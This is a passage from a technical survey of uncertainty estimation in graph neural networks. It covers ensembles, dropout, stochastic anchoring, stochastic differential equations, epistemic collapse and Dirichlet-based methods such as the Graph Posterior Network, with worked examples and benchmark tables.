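| Users who post explicit art | 50.6 | 41.9 | 41.6 |
| Fraudulent websites | 20.4 | 16.5 | 12.0 |

Accuracy in predicting a user's region falls by more than half from the random split to the temporal split, a much larger drop than in the average structural split on citation and co-purchase graphs. Part of the drop in the fraud tasks occurs because average precision falls when fraudulent nodes are rarer, even if the model ranks the nodes equally well. Fraudulent websites make up 0.66% of the test nodes in the random split and 0.15% in the temporal split.

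The last two columns show the effect of including the unlabelled later nodes in training. Including them raises accuracy on the region task from 13.4% to 20.4% but makes almost no difference for website topics. Leakage in the transductive setting can therefore affect accuracy as well as OOD detection, and the size of the effect depends on the graph.

The GraphLand experiments measure predictive performance but not calibration or OOD detection. ECE, Brier score and NLL need only the predicted probabilities and the labels, so researchers could compute them on the existing temporal splits. To measure OOD detection, they would have to keep some early nodes out of training to serve as the ID test set, because every test node in these splits is later than every training node.

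## Ensembles, dropout and other methods that compare several predictions

The softmax probabilities of a single GCN cannot distinguish an ambiguous paper from one in an unfamiliar field. One way to tell the two cases apart is to take several models that all fit the training labels and measure how much their predictions for the same node differ. If the models disagree about a node, the labels do not determine its class, and the uncertainty is epistemic.

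### The entropy decomposition

Suppose $M$ models give a node the class probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_M$, with average $\bar p$. With $H(p)$ for the entropy of the probabilities $p$,

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\Bigl(H(\bar p)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(p_m)\Bigr)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

The aleatoric part is the uncertainty in the models' individual predictions, and the epistemic part is the uncertainty added by their disagreement. The epistemic part is never negative and is zero exactly when all the models give the same probabilities. The table shows three cases with two models and two classes, in nats, the unit of entropy for natural logarithms.

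| Predictions of the two models | Average | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |

The first two cases have the same average, so only the decomposition separates them. The models are confident but disagree in the first, while both are unsure of the node's class in the second. The approach can fail in the third row. If the node belongs to a class that neither model has seen, both are wrong with 90% confidence, yet the epistemic part is zero. The quality of the estimate is therefore limited by the variety among the models, and the methods below differ mainly in how they create that variety.

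### Dropout, DropEdge and Bayesian GCNs

A Bayesian prediction averages over the distribution of plausible weights given the training data. This average is intractable for a neural network, so practical methods draw a few samples of the weights from an approximation to that distribution.

Dropout is the source of samples that takes the least computation. It sets a random share of a network's internal values to zero at each training step to reduce overfitting. Users normally switch it off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on and runs the network $T$ times. *Uncertainty-Matching Graph Neural Networks to Defend Against Poisoning Attacks* (2020) applies this to node classification, averages the $T$ predictions and uses the entropy of the average as the model's uncertainty. This entropy is the total uncertainty in the decomposition above, so an ambiguous node can score as high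 as an unfamiliar one.

DropEdge removes random links from the graph. *Edge-variational Graph Convolutional Networks for Uncertainty-aware Disease Prediction* (2020) uses a graph whose nodes are patients, keeps DropEdge on at test time, and averages the predictions from 128 passes. The passes differ in the graph's links rather than in the network's weights.

In the three-paper example, averaging paper 1's scores with those of its only neighbour lowered its probability of "neural networks" from 95% to 50%. If half of the passes drop the link, the total uncertainty is 0.587 nats, of which 0.442 is aleatoric and 0.145 epistemic. If the neighbour had the same scores as paper 1, dropping the link would change nothing and the epistemic part would be zero. Link removal therefore makes conflict between neighbours appear as epistemic uncertainty, whereas Stadler and colleagues count it as aleatoric.

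Bayesian GCNs make the choice of what is random explicit. Regmi, Li and KC (2026), in *Bayesian Neighborhood Adaptation for Graph Neural Networks*, describe one that treats the observed graph as a single draw from a family of random graphs, and another that puts random on-off masks on both links and internal values. Dropout and DropEdge are special cases of the latter. Their own method makes the reach of message passing random. It gives neighbours $l$ steps away a contribution probability

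$$\pi_l=\prod_{j=1}^{l}\nu_j,$$

where each $\nu_j$ lies between 0 and 1. If the first three values of $\nu$ are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the probabilities for one, two and three steps are 0.90, 0.72 and 0.36. At layer $l$, each internal value takes part in the update with probability $\pi_l$, and otherwise the node keeps the value it had. Different draws thus reach different distances, and their disagreement reflects how much a prediction depends on remote nodes. Regmi and colleagues report well-calibrated predictions and competitive accuracy on homophilic and heterophilic graphs.

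Monte Carlo dropout is commonly worse than training separate models, which Bazhenov and colleagues attribute to the tendency of samples that share one set of trained weights to resemble one another. Results in *Uncertainty Aware Semi-Supervised Learning on Graph Data* (2020) fit that explanation. A GCN with both dropout and DropEdge detected its own misclassified nodes on Cora with an AUROC of 76.6% using aleatoric uncertainty and 56.1% using epistemic uncertainty. On CiteSeer, the AUROCs were 71.1% and 51.2%. Total entropy gave the same AUROC as aleatoric uncertainty on both graphs, which suggests that epistemic uncertainty was too small to change how the nodes were ranked. However, misclassification mostly comes from ambiguity, so this test puts epistemic scores at a greater disadvantage than OOD detection would.

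### Deep ensembles and stochastic anchoring

A deep ensemble consists of $M$ copies of the same network, trained separately from different random starting weights. The copies can settle on different solutions because the networks are large and there are few labels. The method requires no change to the model, but it multiplies the computation for training and prediction by $M$. Some researchers vary more than the starting weights, for example by training each copy on a resampled graph.

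Trivedi, Heimann and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate and Scalable Estimation of Epistemic Uncertainty for Graph Neural Networks*, proposed G-ΔUQ, which gets several predictions from one network by stochastic anchoring, a technique first used on images. The network receives each input $x$ as the pair $(x-c, c)$, where $c$ is a random reference point called an anchor. A feature value of 5 becomes (3, 2) with an anchor of 2 and (1, 4) with an anchor of 4. Both pairs describe the same node, and changing the anchor throughout training pushes the network to make similar predictions for them. Training doesn't enforce this agreement on inputs unlike the training data, so predictions for those inputs can vary with the anchor.

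For a graph, Trivedi and colleagues draw the anchors from a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation of each training feature. Each node gets its own anchor during training, but at test time all nodes share one anchor, and the network repeats the prediction with ten different anchors. The spread $\sigma$ of the scores across anchors can also be used to correct the mean score $\mu$ to $\mu(1-\sigma)$, so a score of 4 with a spread of 0.25 falls to 3.

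The tests used the concept and covariate splits of Gui and colleagues. The table compares a standard GCN with an anchored one on the out-of-distribution test nodes, averaged over five runs. CBAS is a small artificial graph.

| Graph and attribute | Concept: accuracy | Concept: ECE | Covariate: accuracy | Covariate: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, number of links | 58.1 → 59.5 | 0.31 → 0.13 | 47.0 → 51.8 | 0.35 → 0.14 |
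| Cora, number of different words | 60.7 → 62.8 | 0.28 → 0.11 | 60.3 → 63.3 | 0.26 → 0.12 |
| WebKB, university | 25.3 → 28.1 | 0.67 → 0.59 | 12.2 → 11.5 | 0.60 → 0.53 |
| CBAS, colour | 83.0 → 82.9 | 0.17 → 0.15 | 70.3 → 74.6 | 0.27 → 0.17 |

Anchoring lowered the ECE in all eight tests and more than halved it on Cora, but the anchored model was still badly overconfident on WebKB, with an ECE of 0.59 at 28% accuracy. Rescaling the ordinary GCN's confidence using ID validation nodes also gives part of the gain, with less computation. On the concept split of Cora by number of links, rescaling alone brought the ECE down to 0.08, compared with 0.13 for anchoring alone and 0.07 for both. On the matching covariate split, the ECE was 0.16 with rescaling alone, 0.14 with anchoring alone and 0.10 with both.

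These node-level tests did not include a deep ensemble. Of six graph classification tests, a single anchored network had a lower ECE than an ensemble in two, a higher ECE in one, and about the same ECE in three.

### Random noise inside message passing

Another group of methods adds noise to the node representations as they pass through the network. A GNN whose layers add a correction to the previous representation computes $H(t+1)=H(t)+F(H(t))$, where $F$ is a message-passing step. As the steps get smaller, the layer number becomes a continuous time $t$ and the update becomes a differential equation. Adding noise makes it a stochastic differential equation (SDE):

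$$dH(t)=F(H(t))\,dt+G(H(t))\,dW(t).$$

Here $W$ is a random path whose change over a time $t$ has a variance proportional to $t$, and $G$ sets the size of the noise. Each run of the solver draws new noise and gives a slightly different prediction. The entropy decomposition applies to these runs as it does to separate models.

In *Uncertainty Modeling in Graph Neural Networks via Stochastic Differential Equations*, Bergna, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2024) started from a simple noise process with constant settings and learned a GCN for $F$, with a penalty for moving far from the starting process. They withheld one class from training and used the entropy of the prediction to detect nodes from that class. The table gives the AUROC.

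| Graph | Single GCN | Bayesian GCN | Ensemble of GCNs | SDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 70.6 | 71.9 | 70.3 | 76.1 |
| CiteSeer | 79.4 | 82.9 | 81.9 | 82.6 |
| Amazon Computers | 78.0 | 79.1 | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| Amazon Photos | 85.8 | 79.1 | 83.5 | 87.1 |
| PubMed | 61.3 | 53.1 | 61.3 | 62.0 |

The SDE ranked first on three of five graphs, but its lead on Cora is smaller than its standard deviation of 8 points, and its lead on PubMed is under 1 point. Bergna and colleagues also prove that the output variance is at most a constant times the variance of the internal representation, and that a small change in the input features changes the result by a limited amount. Both are upper bounds, so neither ensures that the variance is large at the nodes where the model is wrong.

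The noise at different nodes need not be independent, and the main advance of 2025 was a better way to correlate it. An earlier method, graph neural stochastic diffusion (GNSD), used noise whose covariance is the graph Laplacian $L=D-A$, the matrix with each node's number of links on the diagonal and $-1$ for every linked pair. For the three papers in a row, the noise at papers 1 and 2 then has a covariance of $-1$, and the noise at papers 1 and 3, two steps apart, has none. Xu and Markovich (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimation on Graphs with Structure Informed Stochastic Partial Differential Equations*, replaced $L$ with

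$$K=\left(\frac{2\nu}{\kappa^2}I+L\right)^{-\nu},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\nu$ and $\kappa$ are adjustable positive numbers. With $\nu=1$ and $\kappa^2=2$, the three papers get

$$K=\frac18\begin{pmatrix}5&2&1\\2&4&2\\1&2&5\end{pmatrix},$$

so papers 1 and 3 now share some noise although no link joins them.

Xu and Markovich argue that distant nodes should share noise when a neighbour's class is a poor guide to a node's own class, and that a small $\nu$ achieves this. In their experiments, the best $\nu$ was smaller on such graphs. A small $\nu$ may help partly because it makes the noise stronger. In the three-paper graph, lowering $\nu$ from 2 to 0.5 raises the covariance of papers 1 and 3 from 0.03 to 0.15, but their correlation falls from 0.24 to 0.16 because the noise at every node grows even faster.

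They tested OOD detection on eight graphs with left-out classes, randomly generated links and noisy features, and scored each test in three ways. Their method came first in 50 of the 72 comparisons and second in 21. It sometimes beat GNSD by a very large margin, as with noisy features on Tolokers, a graph of crowd workers, where its AUROC was 95% and GNSD's was 43%. Left-out classes remained hard to detect on the five graphs where a node's neighbours are a poor guide to its class, with AUROCs between 54% and 69%, compared with 97% on Cora. They did not compare the method with deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout or Dirichlet methods.

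Researchers disagree about what the added noise represents. Bergna and colleagues treat it as aleatoric uncertainty and the learned distribution over paths as epistemic. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification on Graph Learning* (2024) describes the noise in GNSD as the model's source of epistemic uncertainty. The entropy decomposition counts any disagreement between runs as epistemic, whatever the noise represents. The survey also warns that the result depends heavily on the choice of noise process. New variants continue to change that process. For example, *Hypergraph Neural Stochastic Diffusion* (2026) adapts the noise to graphs whose edges can join more than two nodes.

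### What five-model ensembles add on eight datasets

All these methods rely on predictions that differ where the model lacks knowledge. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy tested this for deep ensembles in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026). They began with PEMS, a road network on which a model sees traffic speeds at some nodes and must predict the others. For numerical predictions like these, each model outputs a mean and a variance. The average of the variances is the aleatoric part of the uncertainty, and the variance of the means is the epistemic part. If two models predict speeds of 60 and 64, each with a variance of 9, the epistemic part is 4 and the total is 13.

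| Method on PEMS | NLL | Typical error (RMSE) |
|---|---|---|
| Same prediction for every node | 1.37 | 16.4 |
| Single GCN | 2.51 | 13.5 |
| Ensemble of five GCNs | 2.39 | 13.6 |
| Bayesian GCN | 1.32 | 13.4 |
| Gaussian process on the graph | 0.98 | 11.1 |

The GCN predicted speeds better than a constant did, but its NLL was much worse because its predictions were far too confident. The ensemble hardly corrected this, as its uncertainty was low almost everywhere and sometimes rose at the training nodes, where it should be lowest. The Gaussian process, a statistical model in which uncertainty grows with distance from the data, did best. It suits PEMS because speeds vary smoothly along roads and the nodes have no informative features.

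Vieira and colleagues then repeated the comparison on seven other datasets, two of which use whole molecules as inputs. All figures are averages over ten runs. The last column gives accuracy for classification and RMSE for regression.

| Dataset and task | NLL, constant | NLL, single | NLL, ensemble | Accuracy or error, single → ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, classification | 1.946 | 0.612 | 0.600 | 80.6% → 80.8% |
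| CiteSeer, classification | 1.792 | 0.929 | 0.929 | 71.0% → 71.1% |
| Tolokers2, classification | 0.525 | 0.371 | 0.367 | 85.4% → 85.6% |
| MolHIV (molecules), classification | 0.141 | 0.115 | 0.112 | 97.0% → 97.2% |
| Artnet-views, regression | 1.425 | 0.993 | 0.958 | 1.113 → 1.086 |
| Chameleon, regression | 1.415 | 0.868 | 0.749 | 1.215 → 1.132 |
| QM9 (molecules), regression | 1.404 | 0.833 | 0.803 | 0.384 → 0.362 |

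The exponential of a difference in NLL is a likelihood ratio. On Tolokers2, this ratio is $e^{0.371-0.367}=1.004$, so the ensemble gives the true labels 0.4% more likelihood than a single model. The gain was below 1% on the three main classification datasets and about 1% on Cora, compared with about 20% in classic computer vision results. In regression, the typical gain was about 5%, again compared with about 20%, and the largest was roughly 14%, on the heterophilic graph Chameleon. Ensembling sometimes worsened calibration. The calibration error rose from 0.14 to 0.27 on Chameleon but fell from 0.03 to 0.01 on Artnet-views. Ensembles of ten gave nearly the same results as ensembles of five.

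Even these gains came mostly from better predictions rather than better uncertainty. For regression, Vieira and colleagues kept the ensemble's mean but replaced its variance with that of one randomly chosen member. The NLL stayed almost the same on Artnet-views and QM9 and changed somewhat more on Chameleon. For classification, they compared the ensemble's NLL with the average NLL of its members, a gap that grows as the members disagree more about the true class. If two models give the true class 90% and 10%, the average NLL is 1.20 and the ensemble's is 0.69. If they give it 72% and 68%, the gap is only 0.0004. The measured gaps were close to zero, and the best single model sometimes matched the ensemble.

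The decomposition confirmed that the members disagree little. In classification, the epistemic part rarely exceeded 10% of its largest possible value, $\ln C$. In regression, it was well below the aleatoric part, whereas a well-known vision study found it to be about five times the aleatoric part. Vieira and colleagues call this epistemic collapse. They also averaged the members' weights into one network, which generally did worse than a single member. The members therefore had different weights but computed nearly the same function.

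Disagreement matters most under shift, so they also built a covariate shift on the two largest node-level datasets. They split nodes by clustering coefficient, as Bazhenov and colleagues did, but in the opposite direction, putting the nodes with the densest neighbourhoods in the test set. Average precision on Tolokers2 fell from 0.617 to 0.474, and the share of variance explained on Artnet-views fell from 0.60 to 0.36. The ensemble's likelihood gain stayed under 1% on Tolokers2 and under 3% on Artnet-views. This is only one kind of shift, and an unusually difficult one, since standard GNNs cannot count the triangles that define it. A change that the ensemble members cannot detect gives their predictions no reason to diverge, so other shifts could give larger gains.

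### A bound from smooth predictions

Vieira and colleagues trace the collapse to message passing, which makes the predictions of linked nodes similar. Their measure of smoothness is the Dirichlet energy, the sum of squared differences across the edges:

$$\mathcal{E}(z)=\sum_{\{i,j\}\in E}(z_i-z_j)^2,$$

where $z_i$ is the prediction at node $i$ and $E$ is the set of edges. Their theorem assumes that

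- the predictions of a trained model have an energy of at most $\rho$ on average;
- the models fit the training labels, up to a small error;
- every connected part of the graph contains a training node.

When the fit is exact, the variance between models, summed over all nodes, satisfies

$$V_{\text{epi}}\le\frac{\rho-\mathcal{E}_{\min}}{\lambda_U}.$$

Here $\mathcal{E}_{\min}$ is the lowest energy of any predictions that match the labels, and $\lambda_U$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the Laplacian restricted to the unlabelled nodes. This eigenvalue is small when some of those nodes are poorly connected to labelled ones.

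The proof considers how far each model's predictions deviate from the average of all models. The average energy of these deviations equals the average energy of the models minus the energy of their mean prediction. The models' average energy is at most $\rho$, and the mean's energy is at least $\mathcal{E}_{\min}$ because the mean also fits the labels, so the average energy of the deviations is at most $\rho - \mathcal{E}_{\min}$. The deviations are zero at the training nodes and change little along each edge, so they cannot become large elsewhere. Dividing the energy bound by $\lambda_U$ gives a bound on their size.

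In the three-paper graph, suppose paper 1 has the label 1, paper 3 has the label 0, and the models predict a number for paper 2. The smoothest prediction is 0.5, with an energy of $0.25+0.25=0.5$, and $\lambda_U=2$. If the models' average energy is 0.6, their variance at paper 2 is at most $(0.6-0.5)/2=0.05$. If only paper 1 has a label, $\lambda_U$ falls to 0.38, and with an average energy 0.1 above the minimum, the total variance over papers 2 and 3 can be as high as 0.26.

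The models must fit the labels. Otherwise, smooth models could disagree without limit, because adding the same constant to all of a model's predictions leaves the energy unchanged. The third assumption is needed for the same reason. The theorem places no limit on disagreement in a cluster without a labelled node, such as the isolated papers to which GPN assigned the highest uncertainty.

The bound applies only to node-level tasks, so it does not explain the collapse on the two molecule datasets. It also depends on $\rho$ being small. Earlier theory shows that energy can shrink with each GCN layer, but only if the trained weights are not too large. The bound also does not describe training, so it cannot explain why a Bayesian GCN beat an ensemble of GCNs on PEMS. Vieira and colleagues suggest that the Bayesian GCN spreads its samples around one solution, while the ensemble's members settle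 on different solutions that give almost the same predictions.

The effect of heterophily is also uncertain. A model that fits a heterophilic graph must change its predictions from neighbour to neighbour, which raises $\rho$ and loosens the bound. But if all the members learn the same changes, their mean prediction also has a high energy, and they still agree. Vieira and colleagues therefore call heterophily only a plausible mechanism for the larger gain on Chameleon.

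### Small disagreement can still rank nodes

In other studies, ensembles detect shifted nodes well, and they ranked at or near the top on the structural shifts of Bazhenov and colleagues. Those findings do not necessarily contradict these results, because they rely on AUROC, which depends only on the order of the nodes, whereas the likelihood depends on the size of the disagreement.

Suppose two models assign their predicted class probabilities of 80% and 81% at an ID node, and 80% and 84% at an OOD node. The epistemic part is 0.0001 nats at the ID node and 0.0014 nats at the OOD node. Both are negligible compared with the total entropies of almost 0.5 nats, and if the prediction at the OOD node is right, averaging improves its likelihood by only 0.03%. Yet the OOD node has the higher epistemic score, and if this held for every pair of an ID and an OOD node, the AUROC would be 100%.

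The bound also gives a reason to expect the right order in some cases. It allows more disagreement at nodes weakly connected to the labelled ones, and left-out classes on a homophilic graph often form clusters of such nodes.

Tolloso and Bacciu (2025), in *Credal Graph Neural Networks*, reported the two parts of an ensemble's uncertainty separately in left-out-class tests on six graphs. The ensemble was a baseline for their own method, which predicts a range of probabilities for each class. The last column of the table gives the best of five detection scores that need only one model, so it slightly overstates the single model's performance.

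| Graph | Ensemble, aleatoric | Ensemble, epistemic | Best single-model score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coauthor | 95.3 | 94.8 | 94.8 |
| Reddit2 | 58.8 | 72.1 | 69.0 |
| ArXiv | 58.2 | 65.5 | 59.5 |
| Patents | 48.2 | 60.4 | 58.7 |
| Squirrel | 58.3 | 59.1 | 53.8 |
| Chameleon | 74.0 | 30.2 | 58.3 |

On Reddit2, ArXiv and Patents, ranking nodes by disagreement worked 7 to 13 points better than ranking them by the aleatoric part, so disagreement does help identify unfamiliar nodes. The 95% on Coauthor is not evidence that ensembles help, because a single model does as well. Bergna and colleagues also found mixed results. Their ensemble scored 5 points higher than a single GCN on Amazon Computers but 2 points lower on Amazon Photos.

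On Chameleon, disagreement had an AUROC of 30%, which is the wrong order. Small differences between models can therefore follow something other than unfamiliarity.

The two findings are therefore compatible, but no one has shown that the same ensemble both collapses and ranks nodes well. Vieira and colleagues measured likelihood, accuracy and calibration but did not test OOD detection, and Tolloso and Bacciu reported AUROC but not the size of the disagreement. An experiment that measured both AUROC and the size of the disagreement on one graph would settle the question. Until then, an ensemble's disagreement is more useful for choosing which nodes a person should check first than for deciding how much to trust a label.

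## Dirichlet methods that count evidence from neighbouring nodes

An ensemble detects unfamiliar nodes only if its members disagree about them, and on graphs the members often agree. Dirichlet methods instead train one network to predict a distribution over class probabilities, and the spread of that distribution measures epistemic uncertainty. Most Dirichlet methods for graphs gather the evidence for this distribution from a node's neighbours. Researchers disagree about how the uncertainty estimate should change when the neighbours' evidence supports different classes.

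### Evidence as pseudo-counts

The Dirichlet distribution gives a density to every possible list of class probabilities $p=(p_1,\dots,p_C)$:

$$\text{Dir}(p;\alpha)=\frac{1}{B(\alpha)}\prod_{c=1}^{C}p_c^{\alpha_c-1}.$$

The parameters $\alpha_c$ are positive numbers, and the constant $B(\alpha)$ makes the density integrate to one. The average probability of class $c$ is $\alpha_c/\alpha_0$, where $\alpha_0$ is the sum of the parameters. A larger $\alpha_0$ concentrates the distribution more tightly around this average.

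The parameters of a Dirichlet distribution work like counts. With two classes, $\alpha=(1,1)$ makes every split of the probability between them equally likely. After two observations of class A and one of class B, Bayes' rule adds these counts to the parameters, giving $(3,2)$, so the mean probability of A is 60%. In a Dirichlet classifier, the network predicts the counts as an amount of evidence $\beta_c$ for each class at each node, and the node's parameters are $\alpha_c=1+\beta_c$.

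These counts distinguish two cases for which a softmax would give the same output. A node without evidence has parameters $(1,1)$ and a node with 100 pseudo-counts for each class has $(101,101)$, so the average probability of class A is 50% for both. Without evidence, that probability could be anything, but at $(101,101)$ it almost certainly lies between 43% and 57%. The usual epistemic score is therefore $-\alpha_0$, while the aleatoric score depends only on the average probabilities. The entropy decomposition for ensembles also applies, with the average taken over the Dirichlet distribution instead of over models.

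### Evidence from nearby labels

Zhao and colleagues, in *Uncertainty Aware Semi-Supervised Learning on Graph Data*, took the evidence for a node from the labelled nodes around it. Their graph-kernel estimate gives node $i$ the evidence

$$e_{ic}=\sum_{j\,\text{labelled}\,c}\frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\exp\!\left(-\frac{d_{ij}^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the number of links on the shortest path between the two nodes. With $\sigma=1$, a labelled node one link away adds 0.242 pseudo-counts, one at two links adds 0.054, and one at three links adds 0.004. If a paper has a labelled neural-networks paper as a neighbour and two labelled reinforcement-learning papers two links away, its parameters are $(1.24, 1.11)$. The evidence is small, and the estimate is close to even.

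This estimate has no learned parameters and ignores the text of the papers. Zhao and colleagues used it to guide a Bayesian GNN that predicts the parameters $\alpha_i$ from features and links. As Meneghini and colleagues write it, the loss for a labelled node is

$$\mathbb{E}_{p\sim\text{Dir}(\alpha_i)}\|p-y_i\|^2+\lambda\,D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(\text{Dir}(\alpha_i)\,\|\,\text{Dir}(1+e_i)\bigr),$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The second term measures how far the predicted distribution is from the graph-kernel estimate. A further version adds a teacher network to improve accuracy.

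The penalty discourages high evidence far from any label, but it does not limit the evidence the network assigns to unusual features. When Stadler and colleagues replaced node features in CoraML with Gaussian noise, the network's epistemic score had an AUROC of 1.4% for detecting these nodes, so they almost always received more evidence than the clean ones. Computing the kernel also requires the distance from every node to every labelled node, and on large graphs this computation grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes.

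### The Graph Posterior Network

GPN, the method of Stadler and colleagues, derives evidence from features and then spreads it over the links. They began with three axioms for how uncertainty should behave on a homophilic graph:

- Without links, a node's prediction depends only on its own features, and features less like the training data give higher uncertainty.
- If a node is epistemically more certain on its own, its neighbours become epistemically more certain once the links are included.
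- A node's aleatoric uncertainty is higher if its neighbours are aleatorically uncertain on their own, or if their predictions conflict.

The model computes a node's parameters in four steps:

1. A small encoder network maps the features $x_i$ to a short list of numbers $z_i$, without using the links. On CoraML it reduces 2,879 word indicators to 16 numbers.
2. For each class $c$, a normalising flow gives the density $P(z_i\mid c)$. A normalising flow is a chain of invertible functions that reshapes a simple distribution, such as a Gaussian, to fit the data. The pseudo-counts from features alone are $\beta^{\text{ft}}_{ic}=N\,P(z_i\mid c)\,P(c)$, where the number $N$ is the certainty budget.
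3. Personalised PageRank spreads the pseudo-counts: $\beta^{\text{agg}}_{ic}=\sum_j \Pi_{ij}\,\beta^{\text{ft}}_{jc}$. The weight $\Pi_{ij}$ is the score of node $j$ when the walker always jumps back to node $i$.
4. The posterior parameters are $\alpha_{ic}=1+\beta^{\text{agg}}_{ic}$.

Because a density must integrate to one, raising it around the training nodes lowers it elsewhere, so unfamiliar regions receive less evidence. The budget $N$ compensates for the tiny values that densities take in many dimensions. Stadler and colleagues set $N=(4\pi)^{H/2}$ for $H$ latent dimensions, which is about 620 million for 16 dimensions. At the centre of a standard Gaussian in 16 dimensions, this budget gives 256 pseudo-counts.

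Suppose a node has no evidence of its own and two neighbours with 8 pseudo-counts each, and the weights are 0.2 for the node itself and 0.4 for each neighbour. If both neighbours' evidence is for class A, the node receives $0.4\times8+0.4\times8=6.4$ pseudo-counts for A. Its posterior is $(7.4, 1)$, which gives A a probability of 88%. If one neighbour's evidence is for A and the other's is for B, the posterior is $(4.2, 4.2)$ and the probability of A is 50%. The posterior pseudo-counts total 8.4 in both cases, so disagreement between the neighbours raises only the aleatoric uncertainty.

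If noise replaces the features of one of two agreeing neighbours and that neighbour's evidence drops to zero, the posterior becomes $(4.2, 1)$. The prediction doesn't change, because class A still has a probability of 81%, but the epistemic uncertainty rises because the total falls to 5.2.

### The training loss

With $t_i$ for the true class of node $i$, GPN minimises, over the labelled nodes,

$$\mathcal{L}_i=\mathbb{E}_{p\sim\text{Dir}(\alpha_i)}\bigl[-\ln p_{t_i}\bigr]-\lambda\,H\bigl[\text{Dir}(\alpha_i)\bigr]=\psi(\alpha_{i0})-\psi(\alpha_{i,t_i})-\lambda\,H\bigl[\text{Dir}(\alpha_i)\bigr].$$

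The digamma function $\psi$ is close to the natural logarithm for large values, and $H$ is the entropy of the Dirichlet distribution, which is higher when the distribution is more spread out. If the node with posterior $(7.4,1)$ belongs to class A, the first part of the loss is 0.135. With ten times the evidence, the posterior is $(65,1)$ and the first part is 0.015. This part always decreases as evidence for the true class grows, and the entropy term restrains that growth.

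The restraint is weak, because $\lambda$ is 0.001 on CoraML and 0.00001 on the two Amazon graphs. Meneghini and colleagues show that the loss counts a node's single label as if it had been observed $1/\lambda$ times. The ideal evidence at a labelled node is therefore 1,000 pseudo-counts on CoraML and 100,000 on the Amazon graphs, whatever the size of the training set. They use this to prove that the uncertainty of such methods does not vanish as data grows. The total evidence is better suited to comparing the model's uncertainty across nodes than to measuring it at any one node.

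### What the theorems guarantee

Stadler and colleagues prove one theorem for each axiom. In the theorem about features, they multiply a node's feature vector by a growing factor $\delta$. If the encoder uses ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and its weights meet a mild condition, the density of every class tends to zero as $\delta\to\infty$ for almost any direction of the feature vector. A node without links then falls back to the prior $(1,\dots,1)$.

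The theorem for epistemic uncertainty follows from the spreading step. Summing over classes gives $\beta^{\text{agg}}_{i0}=\sum_j\Pi_{ij}\beta^{\text{ft}}_{j0}$, so a node's total evidence rises whenever a neighbour's does. For aleatoric uncertainty, the class proportions after spreading are a weighted average of the neighbours' proportions. The entropy of an average is at least the average of the entropies, so the node is at least as uncertain as its neighbours are on average. Shifting a neighbour's probability away from the most probable class raises the node's entropy further, as long as that class remains the most probable.

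The guarantee for features is narrower than the axiom because it covers only vectors that grow without limit. The features of a CoraML paper are zeros and ones, and a paper from a new field has a typical number of ordinary words, so the theorem does not determine how much evidence the paper receives. The encoder also keeps mainly the information that helps separate the known classes, and Stadler and colleagues acknowledge that GPN will probably miss nodes that are unusual in other respects.

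The other two theorems hold for any graph, but they describe desirable behaviour only on a homophilic one. If a new kind of fraudulent account links only to ordinary customers, GPN adds the customers' evidence to the account, and the account's neighbour-aware uncertainty score falls, however strange its own features are. Changing links has little effect on GPN's average epistemic uncertainty, because it alters which neighbours a node has but not how much evidence a typical neighbour holds. The average stayed constant when Stadler and colleagues changed links.

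### Tests against 13 baselines

Stadler and colleagues compared GPN with 13 other methods on eight citation, co-authorship and co-purchase graphs. On every graph except ogbn-arxiv, they trained on 5% of the nodes and averaged results over ten random splits with ten random initialisations each. The table gives the AUROC of epistemic scores on CoraML, except in the last column, which gives accuracy on the nodes with Gaussian noise.

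| Method | Left-out classes | Bernoulli noise | Gaussian noise | Accuracy on noisy nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN with dropout | 72 | 50 | 71 | 18% |
| Ensemble of GCNs | 74 | 57 | 65 | 21% |
| Graph-kernel network | 82 | 63 | 1 | 17% |
| GPN, features only | 81 | 89 | 100 | 82% |
| GPN, with neighbours | 86 | 55 | 57 | 82% |

The two GPN scores fail in different tests. With Gaussian noise, clean neighbours hide the anomaly, but they also let GPN classify 82% of the noisy nodes correctly.

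An ablation on CoraML's validation nodes shows what each part contributes. APPNP, an earlier GNN, has the same encoder and PageRank weights but spreads ordinary class predictions and uses no densities. In the noise column, the versions with densities use the feature-only score, which APPNP lacks.

| Version | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC, left-out classes | AUROC, Bernoulli noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
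| Densities, no spreading | 52.2% | 0.08 | 70.1 | 83.1 |
| Densities, spreading added after training | 77.1% | 0.30 | 78.5 | 83.1 |
| GPN | 81.6% | 0.13 | 87.3 | 84.7 |
| GPN, spreading the logarithms of the counts | 82.9% | 0.09 | 70.9 | 91.2 |
| APPNP | 82.2% | 0.08 | 84.8 | 60.5 |

APPNP comes within 3 points of GPN at detecting left-out classes, so most of that detection comes from the links. The densities matter much more for feature noise. Adding the spreading step after training, instead of training with it, raises the ECE to 0.30.

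On left-out classes, the graph-kernel network beat GPN on CiteSeer, by 76% to 71%. Stadler and colleagues also tested a form of label propagation that gives each labelled node a fixed amount of evidence for its class and spreads it by personalised PageRank, without features or training. Label propagation's highest class probability beat GPN's epistemic score on PubMed (80% to 74%), Amazon Photos (94% to 92%) and ogbn-arxiv (80% to 75%). On strongly homophilic graphs, distance from the labelled nodes is already a good sign of an unknown class.

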